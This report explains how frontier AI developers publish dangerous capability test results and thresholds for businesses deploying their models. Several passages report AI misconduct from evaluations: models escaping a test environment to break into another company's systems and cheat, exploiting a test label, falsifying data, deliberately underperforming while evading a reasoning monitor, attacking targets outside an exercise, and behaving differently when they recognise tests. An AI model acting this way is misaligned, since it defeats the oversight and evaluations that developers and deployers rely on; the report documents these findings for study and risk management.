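# Communicating dangerous capability evaluation results to businesses that deploy AI models

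## Who deploys frontier models and why dangerous capability tests concern them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or carrying out a crippling cyberattack, or could cause such harm by its own actions. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests and publish results. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people use the models through another company's product, such as a bank's chat window or a programming tool. A business that uses another company's model in its own product or work is called a deployer. Few deployers have a virologist or an AI tester on staff, yet they decide who can use the model and what it can access. What they can learn from a test result depends partly on how they obtain the model.

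### From developer to end user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the supply chain for AI models. Some firms sell computing power and training data, which a developer uses to train a model. A hosting platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure may then offer the model to other businesses, which build products for end users. A deployer can also connect directly to the developer's API, an interface that lets the deployer's software send requests to the model.

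More cloud companies moved to offer OpenAI's models in 2026. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had required developers to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for most OpenAI services. The two companies revised the partnership in April, and a day later Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud would offer the models too, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Google followed in October with a preview for selected customers, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). An Amazon executive told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, that Amazon's Bedrock service alone offers more than a hundred models. The number of buyers has also grown. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's OpenAI service went from about 1,000 client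 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

A deployer may deal only with the platform, which may not have run the tests. Google Cloud sells Anthropic's Claude models in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes one in which Google runs the model, handles the data and sets the usage limits. In the other, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, and Google only handles billing. A model's retirement date can also vary by platform, because Anthropic lets partners set the schedule on platforms they run. Some deployers also use a gateway that forwards requests to several developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that connects to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Warnings about a model have to reach deployers through all these intermediaries or by a separate route.

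### Hosted models and open weights

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or platform's computers, and the deployer sends it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model outside the developer's control.

Developers have less control over an open-weight model than a hosted one when something goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The developer of a hosted model can also watch for misuse and filter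 inputs and outputs, but anyone who holds a model's weights can switch such filters off. Repairs to open-weight models are uncertain too, because the developer cannot make anyone install an update, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Open release therefore shifts oversight from the developer to businesses later in the supply chain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) start from this shift in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that a deployer can accidentally damage a model's safety training, because further training on harmless examples sometimes weakens it. A bank might still have a good reason to pick an open-weight model, because customer data need never leave its own machines. But the bank would take on work that the developer of a hosted model does without being asked, and the developer's test results would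 be relevant to more of the bank's own decisions.

### From a test to a system card

In one common design for a dangerous capability evaluation, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack with and without the model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this design.

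How much a frontier model helps people with dangerous biological work depends on the task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Those models are now well over a year old. Still, writing a protocol and carrying one out are different abilities, and a deployer who saw only one of the two findings would be misled.

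A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model being able to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI names its levels, and its *Cybersecurity checks* classes GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical". Developers sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model has such an ability. Bengio and colleagues write that several did so for models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

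A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of a capability causing harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. This figure is more useful as an example of residual risk than as a measurement of any current product.

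Developers publish this information in two kinds of document. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. For example, a speech recogniser's card might list the languages it handles and its error rate in each. A system card is a longer report published with a frontier model, and it covers the model's dangerous capability evaluations. For a coding model, it might describe how the model performed in hacking exercises, which threshold the developer thinks the model has reached, and which safeguards were added as a result.

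The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns tests that need direct access to the model, including dangerous capability tests, to the developer, so deployers are not expected to repeat them. Under the profile, businesses downstream should use the information the developer gives them, ask for more where they need it, and report incidents back. This division makes sense because a deployer knows its own customers and setting better than the developer does. It also leaves the deployer dependent on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

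### Three deployers and what they decide

Three invented businesses serve as examples. A bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts and cards. A software company resells a coding agent to 100,000 users. In this agent, the model writes, runs and fixes code with little supervision. A biotechnology firm gives its scientists a laboratory assistant that helps them plan experiments and interpret the results. The software company's scale is realistic. Amazon (2026) names Box, a document-management company with more than 115,000 client organisations, among the businesses interested in building agents on OpenAI's models through Bedrock.

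All three are deployers in the ordinary sense, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes finer distinctions. Under *Article 3*, a business that builds an AI system around a model is a "downstream provider", and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. If the bank builds its assistant itself, it is both.

Each business controls five decisions. A dangerous capability result could change some parts of each decision but not others.

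| Decision | What a result could change | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt the model | The biotechnology firm might reject a model whose biology safeguards block its ordinary work | Whether the bank's assistant quotes the right overdraft fee |
| Which version to use | The software company might keep a specialised cybersecurity model for customers it has vetted | How long the platform will keep that version running |
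| Which users and tools to allow | The software company might cut the agent off from the open internet | Whether a particular customer means harm |
| What to log | The biotechnology firm might tie each request to a named scientist | What privacy law and the supplier's contract already demand |
| What to do when the model changes | Any of the three might delay an upgrade until somebody has read the new results | When the developer or the platform makes the change |

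The middle column barely applies to the bank. Using a model to explain card fees creates no new danger, even if the model can also troubleshoot a virus culture. A customer might talk the assistant into behaving like a general-purpose chatbot, but the bank has reason to keep it on banking anyway.

For the biotechnology firm, however, a test on novices is a poor guide to how much a model would help a malicious insider, whether the result is reassuring or alarming. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. Novices lack most of the rungs, while a trained scientist with a laboratory and materials already has many of them.

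The software company changes what the developer tested by adding tools and supporting programs, which can make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues summarise a 2023 study of such additions, most of which improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They doubt that developers can foresee every modification, or that downstream businesses know enough about the underlying model to assess the risks of what they have added. Reassuring results in a system card may therefore not apply to the finished product.

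A supplier's precautions sometimes determine which model a business deploys before the business has formed any view of the risk. Google Cloud designates certain models from other companies as "Advanced AI". A customer must accept a safety addendum before enabling one, and Google then stores all prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless the customer gets an exemption. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the customer must also share this data with Anthropic. Amazon does not require customers who use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock to share data with OpenAI. A bank with strict rules on customer data might well choose its model and platform on these terms alone, regardless of its views on biological weapons risk. The bank could learn little about test results from the "Advanced AI" designation, which covers every version of GPT Luna, OpenAI's fast and cheap model, as well as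 the far more capable Astra. The designation applies to recent Claude Opus models only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work.

### Misuse by a person and harm by the model

A deployer's product can cause harm in two ways. An end user can misuse it by getting the model's help to do damage. The model can also do something harmful while carrying out a task as an agent, taking actions with tools, even if nobody intends harm. CSIS describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing models for cybersecurity skills in a closed environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

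A strong result in a hacking test is relevant to both routes, but the deployer's remedies differ. To deal with misuse, the software company needs to know which customer did what. OpenAI lets deployers attach a safety identifier to each request. This code distinguishes one end user from another without revealing a name. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a certain level and the deployer has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation's access. If the deployer has sent them, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and without them a single customer could interrupt the service for the other 99,999.

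Identifiers don't help when an agent goes wrong while working for an honest customer. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises deployers to check each proposed action against what they have authorised, hold risky changes for human approval, restrict the files and networks the agent can reach, and block actions when no reviewer is available. It also warns that admission to its programme for vetted cybersecurity users does not configure any of these safeguards, so deployers have to set them up themselves.

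The biotechnology firm mainly has to consider misuse by its own staff, as long as its assistant only gives advice. If the firm connected the assistant to a DNA supplier's ordering system or to laboratory robots, it would also have to plan for the assistant's own mistakes.

### When communication is useful

Publishing a result helps a deployer only if four things happen. First, the result has to reach the deployer, perhaps through a cloud platform and a gateway that had no part in the testing. Second, someone at the deployer has to read it, and that person may be choosing among a hundred models based on price and speed. Third, the reader has to understand it, including that a "High" rating in cybersecurity describes what the model can do and doesn't measure how exposed the reader's own business is. Fourth, the result has to change a decision for the better. A bank that drops a model because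 its system card discusses viruses has changed a decision without making its customers safer. The result does help if the software company reads about the same model's hacking skills and takes away its agent's unrestricted internet access.

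## How a test result becomes a published statement of risk

A dangerous capability result often reaches deployers as a single sentence in a system card or launch announcement. Before publishing that sentence, the developer chooses a threat scenario, writes test tasks, tries to draw out the model's full ability, scores the answers, compares the score with a reference point, makes a judgement and adds safeguards. Information is lost at every step. Deployers don't need all of it, but some of it determines whether the sentence applies to their product.

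### From threat scenario to sentence

Testers first decide which attacker they are worried about and what currently hinders that attacker. For OpenAI's "High" level in biology, the attacker is a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and OpenAI hypothesizes that such a person mainly lacks hands-on laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests based on that hypothesis. The scenario does not cover a trained insider at a biotechnology firm.

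The test tasks stand in for the dangerous work. For one of the four tests, scientists wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory and added errors for the model to find and correct. The score doesn't measure how often a good written answer would fix a real experiment. Tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI retired a protein test after discovering that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test software.

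Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may let the model reason for longer, give it tools, or use a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. A percentage reported without these details doesn't show how hard the testers tried. Someone else may still find a better method, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Even the percentage depends on how testers treat refusals. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra got 63% right. OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, in case the model could have answered correctly, and this raised the result to 90%. The expert baseline, which OpenAI took from the experts' most common answers, was 80%. Astra was below that baseline on the first score and above it on the second, and OpenAI used the second.

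Some thresholds have a firmer basis than others. On a virology test, 36 experts averaged 22%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats four-fifths of the others, and Astra scored 56%. For three newer tests of advanced biological skills, OpenAI relied heavily on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting those thresholds was difficult. A reader who sees only "below the threshold" can't tell how the threshold was set.

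Astra passed the threshold on three of the four novice tests. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative and that laboratory studies with human participants could still change its conclusion. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High. But in the summary of findings in the same system card, OpenAI writes that Astra "reaches" the High level, without mentioning the precaution.

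Finally, the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. At OpenAI, an internal report on the safeguards informs an advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision, and the public gets a summary. The published statement may then be more about the safeguards than the capability. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) announces the model's release right after a sentence about the model's "state-of-the-art refusal" of hazardous chemistry and biology requests, and assesses its capabilities elsewhere. A deployer who read only those two sentences would learn that the model often refuses such requests, but not what it could do if it complied.

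### GPT-6 Astra and cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above "High". It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI did not yet have enough evidence to determine whether the model had the capability, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

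By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks on well-defended systems with little or no human direction. It announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its evidence came from automated tests and from long exercises that its own experts supervised.

The best-known number comes from ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. It had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete success for full credit, so the score doesn't mean that it succeeds every time. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed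 flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI warns in the system card that contamination may have inflated the 100% score. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it lists the same score among the model's achievements with no warning beside it. A software company that read only the announcement would have come away with the least reliable of the cybersecurity results.

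The supervised exercises matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours.

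Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class. Different targets, time limits or tools might explain why OpenAI's experts saw successes that Irregular did not. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations.

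On 3 September OpenAI released the model with the system card and a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary reduces the cybersecurity evidence to one sentence about what Astra can do, and most phrases in that sentence refer to something more specific.

| Phrase in the overview | What the testers reported |
|---|---|
| "the right tools and access" | In the supervised exercises, Astra had source code, research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel |
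| "previously unknown security flaws" | Astra found several in the browser and several in the operating system |
| "many well-protected systems" | OpenAI's experts describe two hardened targets; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones |
| "without a person guiding each step" | Experts supervised for safety and checked results, and asked Astra to continue after the first browser attack |

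The sentence fairly summarises a judgement that went beyond any single test. OpenAI also had good reason to be cautious, because a wrong reassurance could do harm. But the software company would need the right-hand column to judge whether its coding agent, with its particular tools and permissions, resembles the system OpenAI tested.

The documents also keep changing, so a deployer who saved the system card on launch day has an outdated copy. The card's change log has six entries for September alone. In one, OpenAI corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. In another, it added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

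### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers of a system card could follow these steps more easily if developers reported them in a standard way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose such a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for question-based tests of chemical and biological capability. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test addresses, how its makers built and scored it, how testers elicited the model's ability, the model's results, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion.

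For full credit on one criterion, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, explain why, and disclose whether it chose those scores before or after running the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices with some science education score 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so the developer must test further.

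The two outcomes therefore deserve different levels of confidence, and a deployer who knows no biology can understand why. "The model scored 58%" would mean little to the bank, but its risk manager could use "a score below 60 would rule this ability out, and the model scored 58". Some tests can't support either conclusion, and the standard requires a developer to say when a test was not central to its assessment. OpenAI has moved toward this in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose contents list separates the tests that informed its judgements from "additional informational assessments".

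STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They wrote it mainly for outside reviewers, who would know how to interpret a description of the grading process. The biotechnology firm might employ someone with that expertise, but the bank almost certainly doesn't.

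Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed then available. For the best-documented test in each report, o3's at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Opus 4's met 11 of 23, and Gemini's met 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so developers could have improved a good deal by copying one another's best practices. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

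Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how an omission can mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, which is more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous model. OpenAI used an easier form of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so there appeared to be no change. On the harder form that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

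The three people who wrote the comparison also helped write the STREAM standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade the reports differently. The reports are more than a year old and predate STREAM. The Astra card gives question counts, expert comparisons and preset thresholds for many of its biology tests, so the old grades probably understate how well OpenAI now reports its results.

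Other developers published far less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tabulated what eight developers had each disclosed about a recent model. It found no mention of biological, chemical or cybersecurity tests for models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta mentioned weapons-related tests of Llama 4 but gave no method or scope. Several of these models have open weights, so the deployers who most need test results may have none.

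### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed to estimate what a person could do if the safeguards failed, for instance because a user tricked the model, retrained it or stole its weights. Testing with the safeguards in place estimates what the current product will do for a user, and the developer can't infer either result from the other.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, assessed the underlying ability of four models, all now old, and their compliance with unsafe requests. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe,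 and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Someone who saw only the knowledge scores in the middle column would treat GPT-4o and o1 alike, although GPT-4o complied several times as often. Someone who saw only the compliance rates in the right-hand column would find o1 no more worrying than Gemini, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if someone got past its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the study by the same researchers, applies cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. The study used 39 requests in one branch of science, so it is better evidence for measuring both knowledge and compliance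 than for ranking the models.

Astra's cybersecurity results show a much wider gap. OpenAI, which rates the model as Critical, tested how often it would complete requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. Astra completed 2.4% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security professionals.

For a hosted model, a deployer mainly needs the result after safeguards, measured in the configuration it will use. The bank would use the ordinary version, so the 2.4% result is closer to its situation than the Critical rating. If the software company gained vetted access for a security product, the 92% result would be much closer to its situation. The interface can also matter, because OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra doesn't cover its Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

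The biotechnology firm also needs to know how often the safeguards block legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. Whether the firm can accept losing one harmless request in twenty depends on which requests are blocked.

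Results from tests run before safeguards are added are still useful to a business deploying a hosted model. They show how much damage could occur if the safeguards failed, which helps the business decide how closely to monitor its product. For an open-weight model, these results matter most because users can remove the safeguards.

Developers and testers also mean different things by testing "before" safeguards. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but a model can still refuse requests because of its training. Bowen and colleagues note that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of earlier Claude models without defining the term, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Results after safeguards are no easier to compare because, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for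 Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### What developers withhold

A full account of a dangerous capability test could help an attacker. A biology question might name a pathogen and a change that makes it more dangerous, and a sample answer would explain how to make that change. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until someone fixes it. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers and did not publish how the attacks worked. It also did not publish its detailed biological attack scenarios, but showed them to selected outside experts.

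Testers also withhold details to keep a test usable. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics so that the developers can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. It publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Developers can still publish much of the detail safely. McCaslin and colleagues print a sample biology question with the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the task demands a detailed plan, what equipment it assumes and how hard it is compared with the rest of the test. If details are too sensitive to publish even in this form, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The Astra card shows that a developer can disclose how long an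 attack took, how much help people gave and whether the target had all its normal protections, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

Most of the missing detail wouldn't help a deployer anyway. The software company needs to know which tools Astra had, but not how it broke into a browser, because the repair should arrive as an ordinary update. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details to protect their commercial value as well as to avoid helping attackers, and a reader can't tell which reason applied.

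An outside body needs good access to a model to make a reliable statement about its risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access, from sending the model requests with minimal background to inspecting its inner workings with comprehensive information. Publishing the access level beside the outside body's verdict would not weaken security and would help a deployer tell a thorough check from a brief one.

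### Models that recognise tests

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. To check whether models can tell the two apart, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study measured this ability only when models were asked to use it, so it doesn't establish that they think about tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

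Other experiments suggest that models both recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. A model behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Apollo also examined Astra over three days and found that it mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model recognised tests so often and the examination was so short.

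When a test measures ability, a model's awareness that it is being tested weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because the model can deliberately fail but can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. Contamination or cheating can still inflate its score. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. The finding that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity is therefore better supported than the finding that it falls short of Critical in biology.

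In tests of behaviour, bad results can also be in doubt if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The software company could use that comparison without resolving the doubt, because stating an agent's limits explicitly takes almost no effort.

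Deployers may miss these doubts, depending on which page they read. OpenAI states in the third point of its safety summary that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. In the system card, OpenAI then refers readers to the limits that test recognition places on the evidence. The separate *Safety overview* page, which is shorter and easier to find, omits this reference.

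## What capability thresholds mean and whether outsiders can understand them

When OpenAI rates a model "High" or "Critical", it applies definitions from a separate document that sets out when the company will add safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents with different labels. To learn what a label means, a deployer has to find the right version of that company's document. Anthropic issued five versions of its document between February and July 2026.

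### The current definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. High capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical. It was still using these April 2025 definitions when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although it had announced two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

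Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, describes four situations that call for stronger protection, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. It does not use grades like High and Critical. Anthropic still uses its older term "AI Safety Level", or ASL, but more narrowly. In 2023 the term could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it. From 2024 it referred only to safeguards, and since February 2026 Anthropic has used it only for protections it already maintains. "ASL-3" now refers to a package of measures, including filters that block weapons-related content, rather than a grade of capability.

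Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. The framework also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the Critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a Critical level before its next full assessment.

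| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for less expert attackers | High: gives a "novice" meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | Critical level: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked level: the same attackers, with significant harm |
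| New kinds of weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production of a regulated or new one without human help | Stands in for the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate level |
| Cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does far more, against many hardened critical systems, or devises new attack strategies from a general goal | No separate threshold | Critical level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
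| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical levels: substantially speeds up AI progress; fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI |

The software company, comparing suppliers for its coding agent, would find no Anthropic cybersecurity threshold to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic does restrict cybersecurity work, through the verified programme that Google Cloud's terms refer to.

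### One definition, word by word

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enabling them to create known threats. An outsider, such as a bank's risk manager who finds this rating on the model behind the bank's assistant, could misunderstand much of what it means.

OpenAI does not define "meaningful" with a number, so a risk manager might take it to mean a large effect or any effect above zero. OpenAI uses numbers only when it sets pass marks for individual tests.

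"Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The risk manager would probably assume that the comparison is with today's internet and rival chatbots. Because the baseline is 2021, a model can be High even if several competitors offer the same help, so the bank might gain nothing by switching to one of them.

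OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's own threshold describes people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A banker would probably take "novice" to mean any member of the public, including every customer who uses the bank's chatbot. Few of those customers would qualify, and those who did would still need materials and a laboratory.

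"Known" excludes new pathogens, which belong under Critical. "Create" leaves out the later step of using the weapon, which Anthropic includes in its threshold.

"Severe" appears throughout OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It has the most precise definition of the framework's terms but might cause the most confusion. OpenAI reserves it for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A bank might call a $50 million fraud severe, although the loss would be thousands of times smaller. If OpenAI found no capability for severe harm in a model, the bank would learn nothing about the risk of a $50 million fraud. OpenAI addresses less serious harms through other policies and safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, says that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

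Readers can also misread the labels, because security staff commonly use "High" and "Critical" as the top ratings for software flaws. Critical usually means that somebody should fix the flaw at once. An engineer at the software company could see "Critical" beside Astra and conclude that the model has a dangerous flaw, when OpenAI means that it is exceptionally good at finding flaws in other software.

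### Capability ratings and remaining risk

All of these definitions describe capability. The labels are easily mistaken for measures of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and journalists have come close to making this mistake. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing models it judged to be "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. OpenAI's term is High capability, but the slip is understandable because its previous rule, as Fortune describes it, barred the release of models above "medium risk". The wording matters because a bank's board would probably react very differently to hearing that its supplier had released a high-risk model than to hearing that the supplier had added safeguards to a highly capable one.

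Google DeepMind separates the two more clearly. It first assesses "inherent" risk, meaning what a model might contribute to without mitigations, and then residual risk. Banks commonly use both terms, so this part of the document might suit the risk manager better than anything OpenAI publishes.

The risk manager would still have to be careful with Google DeepMind's verdict that a residual risk is "acceptable", because the company may take into account what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. That is a sensible way to judge the effect of one release, but it means the company can call a model's risk "acceptable" even when the model is far from harmless.

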